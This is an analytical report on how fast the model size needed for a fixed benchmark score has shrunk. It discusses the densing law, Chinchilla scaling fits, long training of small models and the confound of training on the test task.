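# Whether efficiency gains in the largest language models reach smaller models of a fixed quality

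## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a neural network that is trained on a very large body of text and writes one small piece at a time. Companies have improved these models partly by using more computation to build each new one, and partly by finding methods and data that get more out of the same computation. The best guess in an essay from the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, is that better methods and data reduce the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold.

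A saving of that kind need not make any model smaller, because a company can use it to build a better model of the same size or a larger one. The question here is whether the model size needed for a fixed level of quality also shrinks as the largest models improve, and if so, by how much and why.

### GPT-4 and a model for the desktop

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists results on dozens of exams but omits the model's size, its hardware and the computation used to train it, on grounds of competition and safety. The commonly cited size comes from a leak. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, described a model with more than one trillion parameters (the learned numbers that a model stores), and the details behind that article's paywall soon appeared on Twitter. Those details included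 a size of about 1.8 trillion parameters, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023). Months earlier, The Decoder had reported a count of one trillion, citing the news site Semafor. OpenAI has never confirmed any of these numbers.

In April 2024 Microsoft published Phi 3 Medium, which has 14 billion parameters and runs on a desktop computer with one good gaming graphics card. In a table by Epoch AI, Phi 3 Medium scores 33% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 31%. Phi 3 Medium is smaller than GPT-4 by a factor of nearly 130 if the leaked size of GPT-4 is right, or about 70 if Semafor's figure is right.

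This is a low bar, since the questions have four options and guessing gives 25%. But by August 2025 OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, with about 22 billion parameters, had scored 62% in the same table, twice GPT-4's score. So a given score now requires a smaller model than it used to. We can't tell why from the two scores, and explaining it requires some definitions.

### Terms

Size here means a model's total number of parameters. Tokens are the pieces of text, whole words or parts of words, that a model reads and writes. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard approximation, 6 × parameters × training tokens. Running the trained model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token.

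Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer. It grows with the size of the model, the length of the answer and the number of attempts. A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, so it uses a lot of test-time compute. gpt-oss-20B is a reasoning model and Phi 3 Medium is not.

A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into blocks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. The parameters used for a given token are the model's active parameters, and these are the ones to use in the two approximations above. According to the leaked account, GPT-4 has sixteen experts of about 111 billion parameters each and uses two at a time. That makes about 222 billion active parameters in the experts, out of 1.8 trillion in total. By this count, the gap between GPT-4 and Phi 3 Medium narrows from a factor of nearly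 130 to about 16. Active parameters determine how much computation each token takes, while total parameters determine how much memory the model needs.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, so outsiders know its size and anyone with the hardware can run it. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. In this report, a fixed quality level means a stated score on a stated benchmark, such as 47% on GPQA Diamond. Capability density measures progress at a fixed quality level. It is the size a reference model would need to match a given model's score, divided by the given model's actual size.

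Benchmark scores are an imperfect measure of quality. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 scored 92.0% on GSM-8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and discloses that it included part of the benchmark's training set in GPT-4's training data. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open-weight models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, which would make equal scores overstate how far the small models have caught up in ordinary use.

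### Three reasons why a smaller model can reach the same score

A model's score depends on its size, on the number of tokens in its training, on its test-time compute, and on the methods and data that went into it. For the training side there is a well-known formula, which researchers at DeepMind fitted in 2022 to the results of over 400 training runs while developing a model named Chinchilla:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

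Here $L$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants that the researchers estimate from the runs. Lower loss correlates closely with higher benchmark scores, as Sardana and colleagues confirmed on their own models. Shrinking the model makes the term with $N$ larger. To keep the loss the same, a developer has to reduce the term with $D$ by training on more text, or find methods or data that improve the constants. Test-time compute is not in the formula because it is used after training, and it can raise a score without changing the loss.

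**A research gain** is a better method or better data that raises a model's score at the same size, training compute and test-time compute. Only a research gain counts as transfer in the strict sense, because it needs no extra compute each time the model runs. Researchers usually express it as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to raise the score as much without the improvement. Some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that their compute-equivalent gain grows with the training compute used, so they may help the largest models a lot and small ones only a little.

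A compute-equivalent gain differs from a reduction in model size. The DeepMind researchers found that training compute is used most efficiently when model size and training tokens grow roughly in proportion. Training compute depends on the product of the two, so under that rule a method that halves the compute needed for a given score shrinks the model only by a factor of √2, or about 30%. Making the model a hundred times smaller would take a ten-thousandfold gain in compute. In 2020, OpenAI reported separate savings for training and running image classifiers. By 2019, matching AlexNet, a landmark classifier from 2012, took 44 times less training compute, while the compute needed to run a classifier of that standard had fallen 18-fold in five years. OpenAI suggested, from only a handful of data points, that the two might improve at similar rates.

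**Longer training** means training a smaller model on more text so that it matches the quality of a larger one. Sardana and colleagues consider a developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects to process 2 trillion tokens for users over the model's lifetime. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on more data can reach the same loss, and total computation then falls by $1.7 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, or 17%. At 2 operations per parameter per token, processing the users' tokens takes $2.8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP instead of $5.2 \times 10^{22}$, a saving of $2.4 \times 10^{22}$. These figures imply that the extra training takes roughly $0.7 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP.

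The developer pays for the longer training up front and recovers the cost only if the model gets enough use. Sardana and colleagues find almost no gain when the model is expected to process far fewer tokens in use than in training. They also assume that the same company trains and runs the model. With an open-weight model, the developer pays for the extra training but the savings go to whoever runs the model, so the developer needs some other reason to do it. Companies still do it on a large scale. Google trained its open-weight Gemma-2-9B on 8 trillion tokens, according to *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025). That is nearly 900 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 in *Chinchilla*-style training.

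**More computation per answer** shifts the burden to whoever runs the model, who waits longer and uses more electricity for every question. Suppose a model with 14 billion parameters writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers. By the same approximation, this takes $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ operations. A model with 222 billion active parameters that answers in 500 tokens needs slightly fewer, about $2.2 \times 10^{14}$. The small model still needs far less memory, which may be the whole reason for using it, but it saves no computation here.

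Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is hard to fit into this accounting. The essay from Epoch AI mentions DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the teacher's training compute. If we count only the small model's compute, that looks like a research gain through better data. But the 3% leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. When a small model owes its score to distillation, the progress did reach it, but only because someone had trained a large model first.

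### Cheaper or better

When a laboratory finds a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 2, it has to decide how to use the gain. Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives an example in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Before the discovery, a $10 million training run yields a model that scores 40% on some coding task, and a $100 million run yields one that scores 60%. Afterwards, the same scores cost $5 million and $50 million.

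The laboratory can therefore reach 40% at half the cost, or keep spending $10 million and get the score that $20 million would have bought before. That score would be about 46% if scores rise steadily by 20 points for every tenfold increase in spending, as the two runs suggest. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls the lower cost of a given performance the access effect, and the higher performance at a given cost the performance effect. Both follow from the same discovery, but in the paper's model the access effect lets smaller developers reach last year's level, while the performance effect keeps the biggest spenders ahead.

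Neither option requires a small model. A laboratory that wants one has to choose to train it, for instance by spending the $10 million on a network half the size and training it for longer. Amodei says companies use the gains to train smarter models and also increase their spending. Anthropic's spending on computation is consistent with that. It rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, though the total covers running models as well as training them.

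### Why size matters in itself

A model's size matters apart from its price because shrinking a model changes where it can run, while lowering its price does not. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark performance has fallen by a factor of five to ten a year, and attributes this to economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms together. Competition among sellers or a new generation of chips can make the same large model cheaper to use without reducing its number of parameters.

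A device's memory sets a hard limit on the size of the model it can run. A common form of compression stores each parameter in four bits, or half a byte. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) note in *Intelligence per Watt* that at this precision, Mixtral-8x7B, with 47 billion parameters, fits on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and gpt-oss-120B fits in the 128 gigabytes of a high-end Apple computer. GPT-4 at its reported size would need about 900 gigabytes.

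Speed is the next constraint. Patel and Wong explain that a model without experts has to read all its parameters from memory for each token it writes. A mixture-of-experts model needs to read only the active ones. Among the main machines that Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested, the slowest memory delivers 546 gigabytes per second. A 14-billion-parameter model in four-bit form takes up 7 gigabytes, so that machine could run it at no more than 78 tokens per second. With 222 billion active parameters, the limit would be about 5, even if the whole model fitted in memory.

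A smaller model does less computation per token, but people's own hardware is less energy-efficient than data-centre hardware. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that cloud chips delivered at least 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as local chips running the same models. The user also pays for the electricity. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) compares this burden with the advantages of running a model at home, including privacy, quicker responses and lower long-term costs.

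A company that offers a model only as an online service keeps control of it, because the company can monitor use and cut off access. Pilz and colleagues point out that nobody can take back a model's parameters once its developer has published them. How many people can run a published model depends on its size, since most people could get a gaming card that runs a small model but not the rack of servers a large one needs.

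The answer may also depend on what a test measures. A model can work through a calculation or a proof in writing, so a longer answer may make up for a smaller network. But a model that never stored an obscure person's birthplace cannot work it out by writing more. The model size needed for a given score may therefore fall quickly on mathematics and slowly on rare facts, and many benchmarks mix the two.

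## The densing law: how fast the size needed for a given score has fallen

In *Densing Law of LLMs* (December 2024), Xiao, Cai and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest introduced capability density and used it to estimate how fast small models were catching up. They found that the highest density among open-weight models doubled about every 3.3 months. If that rate holds, a little over three months after a record-setting model appears, a model half its size can match its scores.

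### How the researchers measure density

Xiao and colleagues built their baseline for measuring density from six small models of the same design, with between 5 million and 830 million parameters. They trained these on varying amounts of text, from 10 to 60 tokens per parameter, taken from the training corpus of MiniCPM-3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model the team had developed for phones and similar devices.

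They then measured how well each small model predicts the correct answers to benchmark questions. The measure is a loss, as in the *Chinchilla* formula, but it covers only the words of the answer. Most benchmarks supply no worked solution, so the researchers had GPT-4o write out the reasoning steps and included those words as well. To the results they fitted a formula with four constants, $a$, $b$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

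$$L = aN^{-\alpha} + bD^{-\beta}$$

As before, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. This gives the loss for any size, but the researchers also needed a way to get from loss to score. The six small models were no help there, because most of them do no better than guessing on the benchmarks. So the researchers took stronger open-weight models, measured the loss and the score of each, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

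$$S = \frac{c}{1 + e^{-\gamma(L - l)}} + d$$

The curve flattens near the score expected from guessing when the loss is high and near the top score when the loss is low. To test the curve, the researchers fitted it only to models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, and it still predicted the scores of two models with tens of billions.

To find the density of some other model, they run both formulas backwards. They take the model's score, read off the loss that goes with it, and solve for the size at which a reference model would have the same loss. The result is the effective size, $\hat{N}$, and density $\rho$ is effective size divided by actual size:

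$$\hat{N} = \left(\frac{L - bD_0^{-\beta}}{a}\right)^{-1/\alpha}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\hat{N}}{N}$$

The researchers set $D_0$ to 1 trillion tokens, so every reference model is trained on that amount. Google's Gemma-2-9B has a density of about 3, which means a reference model would need about 27 billion parameters to match it. Llama-1, which Meta released in February 2023, has a density below 0.1, so a reference model less than a tenth of its size would match it.

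### The law and its predictions

Xiao and colleagues calculated the density of 29 open-weight base models. A base model has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. The scores come from five benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), BBH (logic puzzles), MATH (competition problems) and the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP. The researchers then fitted a line to the models that set a new density record when they came out:

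$$\ln(\rho_{\max}) = At + B$$

Here $t$ is the number of days since the release of Llama-1. Density doubles whenever $At$ grows by $\ln 2$, or 0.693. With $A$ at about 0.007 a day, this takes 0.693 / 0.007 = 99 days, or 3.3 months. Elsewhere the paper gives a more exact slope of 0.0073, which gives a doubling time of 95 days.

For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released in February 2024, has about 35% as many parameters as Mistral-7B, which came out 127 days earlier, and did at least as well. The densing law predicts 41% for a gap of that length.

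The team later extended the sample to 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025, and the doubling time rose slightly to 3.5 months, according to *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* from Tsinghua University. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the extended version in November 2025.

Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters sets the density record on the day of its release. The size needed for its score after $t$ days is then $70 \times e^{-At}$ billion:

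| Slope $A$ per day | Doubling time | Size needed after one year | Size needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0073 (2024 fit, exact) | 95 days | 4.9 billion | 0.34 billion |
| 0.0070 (2024 fit, rounded) | 99 days | 5.4 billion | 0.42 billion |
| 0.0065 (published update) | 3.5 months | 6.5 billion | 0.60 billion |
| 0.0048 (before ChatGPT, MMLU only) | 144 days | 12 billion | 2.1 billion |

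The last row comes from a separate comparison in the 2024 paper, in which Xiao and colleagues used MMLU alone to look further back. They found that density grew 50% faster after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, which they attribute to extra investment and the spread of good open-weight models. The rate could change again if investment slows.

Over two years, a small difference in the slope can change the predicted size from 0.60 billion parameters to 0.34 billion, or about half. The formula also has no lower limit. With a slope of 0.007, it predicts that after three years a model with 33 million parameters would match the original 70-billion-parameter model. Xiao and colleagues expect the law to hold "for a considerable period", but it can't continue to sizes that small. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) notes that models with 135 million and 270 million parameters still score near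 random on several standard tests.

Most large models do not set density records, and small models can match their scores sooner. Llama-3.1-405B was among the best open-weight models of 2024, yet it had a lower density than some much smaller ones. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training a model that large on enough text.

### A tenfold fall on a public leaderboard

Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, found a similar rate with a simpler method. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, used to run a leaderboard that tested open-weight models on six benchmarks. Puri downloaded the results for over 5,000 models and averaged each model's six scores. Puri then took the models above a given average at a given date and found their 25th-percentile size, the size that a quarter of them fall below.

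The model size needed for an average score of 35% fell about tenfold in a year. That is a halving every 3.6 months, almost exactly the rate in the published densing law. The highest average on the leaderboard was 52%, so 35% was a middling score. Puri repeated the analysis for each benchmark separately and found similar trends.

The year in question is earlier than the paper's date suggests. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, date the leaderboard's retirement to 13 March 2025, so Puri's data can't run past the spring of 2025. Both measurements therefore cover much the same period, and they draw on overlapping benchmarks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

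A 25th percentile can also fall without any progress at small sizes. Suppose one model with 7 billion parameters passes the 35% mark, along with a few dozen larger ones. If users then upload fifty slightly modified copies of the small model, the percentile drops to 7 billion, although nobody has reached the score with a smaller model. The leaderboard contained many models built on the same few base models. Xiao and colleagues avoid this problem by tracking the record instead of a percentile.

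### The yardstick and the record holders

The doubling time depends on the choice of reference model. If another design needed half as many parameters for every level of loss, all densities would halve and the slope would stay the same. But the slope would change if the other design benefited more or less from added size, as measured by $\alpha$. Suppose the part of the loss that depends on size, $L - bD_0^{-\beta}$, falls by 10%. Effective size then rises by 42% if $\alpha$ is 0.3, but only by 30% if $\alpha$ is 0.4, so the doubling time would be a third longer with the higher value. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the growth rate depends on the reference models and the benchmarks.

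They also extend the reference curve far beyond the six models used to fit it. The largest of these has 0.83 billion parameters and was trained on at most 50 billion tokens. An effective size of 27 billion parameters at 1 trillion tokens is more than 30 times as large, with 20 times as much text. The check on the two bigger models supports the step from loss to score, but it doesn't test whether the step from size to loss holds at that scale.

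Fitting only the record holders is reasonable for finding how small a model can be, since one good small model is enough to show that. But a record can only rise, so a straight line will usually fit it well, and the reported fit ($R^2$ of 0.91 or 0.93, depending on the passage) is weaker evidence for a steady exponential than it seems. Records also tend to go to models whose scores are inflated by luck or by tuning to the tests.

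MiniCPM-3-4B, one of the two models with a density of about 3, is the team's own. It was trained on the same corpus as the reference models, which have a density of 1 by definition, so better data can't explain its higher density. The difference must come from more training, a better recipe or an error in the long extrapolation.

### Practice for the test

A developer can raise a small model's score by training it on the kind of question used in a benchmark. A model that has seen thousands of multiple-choice questions handles the format better, even if none of them appear on the test.

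Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much this matters. They compared base models trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to mention such data in their technical reports. The 56 models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. At equal training compute, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

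The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on relevant material and tested it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both tests, a difference that is not statistically significant. The older models gained far more from the extra training, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

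Two further experiments support that explanation. When the researchers gave the practice only to older models, those models scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than they did without it, about the same as the newer models' earlier lead. The researchers also took ARC and HellaSwag, two benchmarks on which newer models had no advantage, and rewrote them as multiple-choice tests like MMLU. Newer models then had a large advantage. The questions had not changed, so memorised answers are an unlikely cause.

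Part of the apparent shrinkage behind the densing law may therefore come from comparing a newer, smaller model that has practised for the test with an older, larger one that has not. If the older model had the same practice, the newer one would have to beat a higher score and would need more parameters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues find that the problem extends to five of the six benchmarks in Puri's average, and MMLU and BBH are also among the five that Xiao and colleagues use.

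It is hard to say how much of the shrinkage disappears after the correction. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues hold training compute fixed, while the densing law lets it grow, so a small model trained on ten times as much text may well keep a real lead. The correction is also imperfect. According to *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), comparisons on reasoning tasks depend heavily on which practice data the evaluators choose, and the practice set for MMLU is mainly reading comprehension, although the test covers general knowledge.

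Xiao and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They left out models with assistant training because the training data may resemble the tests, and they concede that many developers now put such data into the base model too. Their remedy is to switch to newly written benchmarks, which would deal with memorised questions. But a new multiple-choice test would still favour models trained on multiple-choice questions.

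Zhang and colleagues found some evidence against heavy tuning to the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. They tested whether, among 90 models, those released after the competition scored higher on it than their results on an older maths test would predict, and found a small difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.15). However, general practice on competition problems would raise both scores, so this comparison would not detect it.

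### Models released since the fit

The published fit ends in April 2025. Two studies from 2026 cover later models, but they measure points gained at a fixed size rather than parameters saved at a fixed score.

Zhang and colleagues combined about 5,000 leaderboard results with more than 2,000 tests of their own, on models released up to March 2026. They estimated the score that only the top 2% of models of a given size exceed. For models with 13 billion parameters, this score rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest problems in MATH between the start of the data in 2022 and the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that relies more on knowledge than MATH does, it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear lead there.

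*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* fits benchmark scores to both model size and release date, using results that developers published for up to 30 open-weight models per benchmark. For models of the same size, scores rose by 2.0 points a month on GPQA Diamond, 0.8 on MMLU-Pro and 0.6 on MMLU, while scores on rare facts barely changed.

Small models have kept improving since the densing law's data ended, but much faster on some tests than on others. Xiao and colleagues expected only slight variation between benchmarks. Three of their five benchmarks test mathematics and programming, so their average probably overstates how fast the required size falls for work that depends on knowledge.

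### What goes into the rate

The density formula has no term for test-time compute. This matters little in the 2024 fit, because base models with ordinary prompts don't write the very long answers that reasoning models do. Zhang and colleagues' sample includes reasoning models such as gpt-oss, but their estimate of the 13-billion ceiling accounts only for size and date. Some of the rise in mathematics may therefore come from longer answers.

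Xiao and colleagues propose to fix this by measuring density in computation per answer instead of parameters. A model that matches a reference model ten times its size but writes ten times as many tokens would have a density of 10 by the current definition and 1 by the proposed one.

Training tokens vary even more. Meta trained Llama-1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion, and Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in density largely to more and better training data. Their fixed baseline of 1 trillion tokens amplifies the effect. Even with unlimited parameters, a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens can't have a loss below $bD_0^{-\beta}$. As another model's loss approaches that level, its effective size grows without limit. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens can get much closer to that level than one trained on 1.4 trillion.

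Distillation plays a smaller part, at least in the 2024 data. Xiao and colleagues compared several compressed models with their larger originals, and most of the compressed models had a lower density. They suspect that developers trained these models too little. The exception was Gemma-2-9B, which Google distilled from a 27-billion-parameter model. It ties with MiniCPM-3-4B for the highest density.

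By a rough calculation, research gains alone could explain little of the densing law's rate. At a slope of 0.007, the required size falls 13-fold in a year. Under the *Chinchilla* rule, a fall that large would require a compute-equivalent gain of about 166-fold (roughly the square of 13), more than three times the top of Epoch AI's range. Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year would shrink the 70-billion-parameter model to about 22 billion parameters after one year, while the densing law puts it at 5.4 billion.

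Longer training could account for much of that difference. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that using one to two orders of magnitude more training compute reduces the compute needed to run the model roughly tenfold. Training for the tests could also account for some of the difference. The densing law measures the fall in size from all these causes together.

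## Small models trained longer, and scores at a fixed training budget

Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in April 2024, is a well-known example of a small model with very long training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained the Llama 3 family on about 15 trillion tokens, which is roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this ratio with the roughly 20 tokens per parameter that make the best use of training compute. For a model this size, that would be 160 billion tokens.

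By the usual approximation, training Llama 3 8B took about $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Training DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens took $5.9 \times 10^{23}$. Meta therefore used more computation to train the small model than DeepMind used to train one almost nine times its size.

### Why developers train past the optimum

Chinchilla was itself a smaller model trained for longer. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), DeepMind's researchers predicted that the compute used to train their earlier model Gopher could have produced a better model with a quarter of the parameters and four times as much text. They trained Chinchilla to test this, and it outperformed Gopher. This reduction in size was a research gain because it required no extra training compute, but shrinking the model further at the same quality does require more.

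A smaller model uses less compute for each answer, so with enough use the savings exceed that extra training compute. In another example from Sardana and colleagues, a developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter *Chinchilla*-style model and expects to process 10 trillion tokens for users. Training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text reduces total compute by 28%. Meta gives a similar reason for its small models, saying that they do better than compute-optimal models that need the same compute to run.

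*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) adds that training a small model for longer is also worthwhile when a system generates many answers to the same question and uses the best one. A model half the size can generate twice as many answers with the same computation.

The table shows how far some developers have extended the training of small models. The counts for Llama 2 and Gemma come from the same paper, Olmo 3's from *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026), Index-1.9B's from the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), and LFM2.5's from Liquid AI's model card, *LFM2.5-1.2B-Base*.

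| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 290 |
| Gemma 7B | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 860 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 860 |
| Index-1.9B | 1.9 billion | 2.8 trillion | 1,500 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 1.17 billion | 28 trillion | 24,000 |

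*Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) covers 257 base models whose developers report both parameter and training-token counts. Among dense models, the median is about 6,800 tokens per parameter below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 between 10 and 100 billion. Mixture-of-experts models have a median of 1,640 tokens per active parameter. Some developers don't disclose token counts. According to the vendor Kili Technology, Google has published none for any size of Gemma 4, its 2026 family of open-weight models.

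The ratio of training tokens to parameters is highest for the smallest models, partly because a company that has collected a large body of text can use it to train models of every size. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter flagship on 15.6 trillion tokens, about as many as it used for its 8-billion-parameter model. The flagship's ratio is only 39 tokens per parameter, and Meta considers that model roughly compute-optimal.

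### How small a model can get by the loss formula

The *Chinchilla* loss formula gives a rough idea of how much smaller a model can get through longer training alone. It needs reliable constants, and the original ones have a known fault. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of DeepMind's training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. They found that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early. Its constants implied that a model like Chinchilla should get about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind's other methods and Chinchilla itself pointed to 20. The refitted formula agrees with 20:

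$$L = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}$$

For Chinchilla, with $N$ at 70 billion and $D$ at 1.4 trillion, the size term is 0.0815 and the data term is 0.0752. They add up to 0.1567, and the loss is 1.974.

Now suppose a developer wants the same loss from a model with 20 billion parameters. The size term rises to 0.1260, which leaves only 0.0307 for the data term. The developer therefore needs

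$$D = \left(\frac{2085.43}{0.0307}\right)^{1/0.3658} \approx 16 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

That is about 810 tokens per parameter and takes 3.3 times Chinchilla's training compute. Running the smaller model saves $10^{11}$ operations per token, so the savings match the extra training compute after about 14 trillion tokens of use.

The same calculation for other sizes shows how quickly the cost rises:

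| Parameters | Training tokens needed | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (Chinchilla = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1 |
| 40 billion | 2.9 trillion | 72 | 1.2 |
| 30 billion | 5.0 trillion | 170 | 1.5 |
| 20 billion | 16 trillion | 810 | 3.3 |
| 15 billion | 76 trillion | 5,100 | 12 |
| 12 billion | 1,300 trillion | 110,000 | 160 |

More than halving the model, from 70 to 30 billion parameters, costs only 50% more training compute. Going from 20 to 15 billion takes another 60 trillion tokens. Below a certain size, no amount of text is enough. Even with unlimited text, which would reduce the data term to zero, the size term must not exceed 0.1567:

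$$N_{\min} = \left(\frac{482.01}{0.1567}\right)^{1/0.3478} \approx 10.7 \text{ billion}$$

By this formula, longer training can shrink a compute-optimal model by a factor of at most 6.5. After training a model close to its minimum size, a developer cannot get another reduction the next year by training even longer.

Most of the models in the table of token counts are well along this curve. By the formula, Llama 3 8B matches a *Chinchilla*-style model of about 33 billion parameters, which would have taken less than a fifth of the training compute. LFM2.5-1.2B is even further along. Liquid AI says in *Introducing LFM2.5* that it extended training from 10 to 28 trillion tokens. By the formula, this reduced the loss about as much as 10% more parameters would have. Liquid AI makes the model for phones and other devices with little memory, which may justify the extra training.

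### How far to trust these figures

All of this extrapolates far beyond DeepMind's training runs, which went up to a little over 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. Training on 16 trillion tokens would be more than 30 times as long as the longest of those runs.

The result also depends heavily on the constants. With DeepMind's original constants, the 20-billion-parameter model needs only 5.3 trillion tokens and 9% more compute than Chinchilla, and the minimum size falls to 3.9 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model could match Chinchilla with 7.6 times its training compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a similar estimate, a tenfold saving in running the model in exchange for 10 to 100 times the training compute. With the refitted constants, a 7-billion-parameter model can never match Chinchilla. The refitted constants deserve more weight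 because they describe the recovered runs better.

Experiments with very long training suggest that even the refitted formula may overestimate the benefit of more text. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. When they fitted the formula only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated that benefit. With the constants fitted to all their runs, the 20-billion-parameter model needs about 40 trillion tokens instead of 16 trillion, although the published constants are rounded and this number is very rough.

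Sardana and colleagues also looked for a critical size below which no amount of training would be enough, but found no evidence of one, because the loss of their models never stopped falling. An earlier writer had put this size at about 30% of the compute-optimal size. The result doesn't rule out a minimum size, because a loss can keep falling while it approaches a limit, and only the smallest model was trained on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. For that model, the refitted formula predicts that unlimited further text would lower the loss by about 0.07, while the model's small size accounts for 0.69.

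The equation may also have the wrong form, because it adds the effects of size and data as if they were independent. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) examined hundreds of training runs and found that increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the separate effects would suggest. The equation's errors were largest where size and data were most out of balance, as they are in small models with long training. Raising the sum of the two terms to a fitted power cut the average error from 5.2% to 0.7% on the paper's own runs furthest outside the fitted range.

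An error of 5% would be large here, because the 20-billion-parameter model's loss would be only 2.3% higher than Chinchilla's if it were trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. All the extra training in the example is needed to close that gap.

Other published constants give different minimum sizes for matching a model like Chinchilla. The constants from Videau and colleagues imply about 7 billion parameters on one set of runs and 13 billion on another. Those from Huang and colleagues, who worked with models under 1 billion parameters, imply about 21 billion, in which case the 20-billion-parameter model could not match Chinchilla. These groups used different text, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Every one of these formulas also contains a term that only more parameters can reduce, so the existence of a minimum is partly an assumption.

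### How better methods and data move the minimum

Some improvements reduce the amount of text a model needs without changing the minimum size. If better data makes each token as useful as two, the 20-billion-parameter model needs 8 trillion tokens instead of 16 trillion. But the minimum size is for a model trained on unlimited text, so it stays at 10.7 billion parameters.

To lower the minimum, a method has to let a model perform better with the same number of parameters. Huang and colleagues tested a method called latent feedback. For each token, an ordinary model produces a series of internal states and uses the last one to predict the next token. With latent feedback, the model also adds that last state to its input for the next token. In their tests, this made a model perform like an ordinary one with 1.10 to 1.19 times as many parameters. If that held at larger sizes, it would lower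 the minimum from 10.7 billion parameters to between 9 and 10 billion.

The method uses 20% to 27% more training compute per token, but at equal model size and total training compute it gave a lower loss when the model was trained on more than about 75 different tokens per parameter, as most current small models are. Generating each token takes the same compute as before, but processing the user's prompt takes more. Under those conditions, the method is close to a pure research gain for small models.

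In every case used for the fit, spending the same training compute on a slightly larger ordinary model gave a lower loss than using latent feedback. Latent feedback is therefore useful only when something other than training compute, such as a device's memory, limits the model's size. The largest model tested had 778 million parameters.

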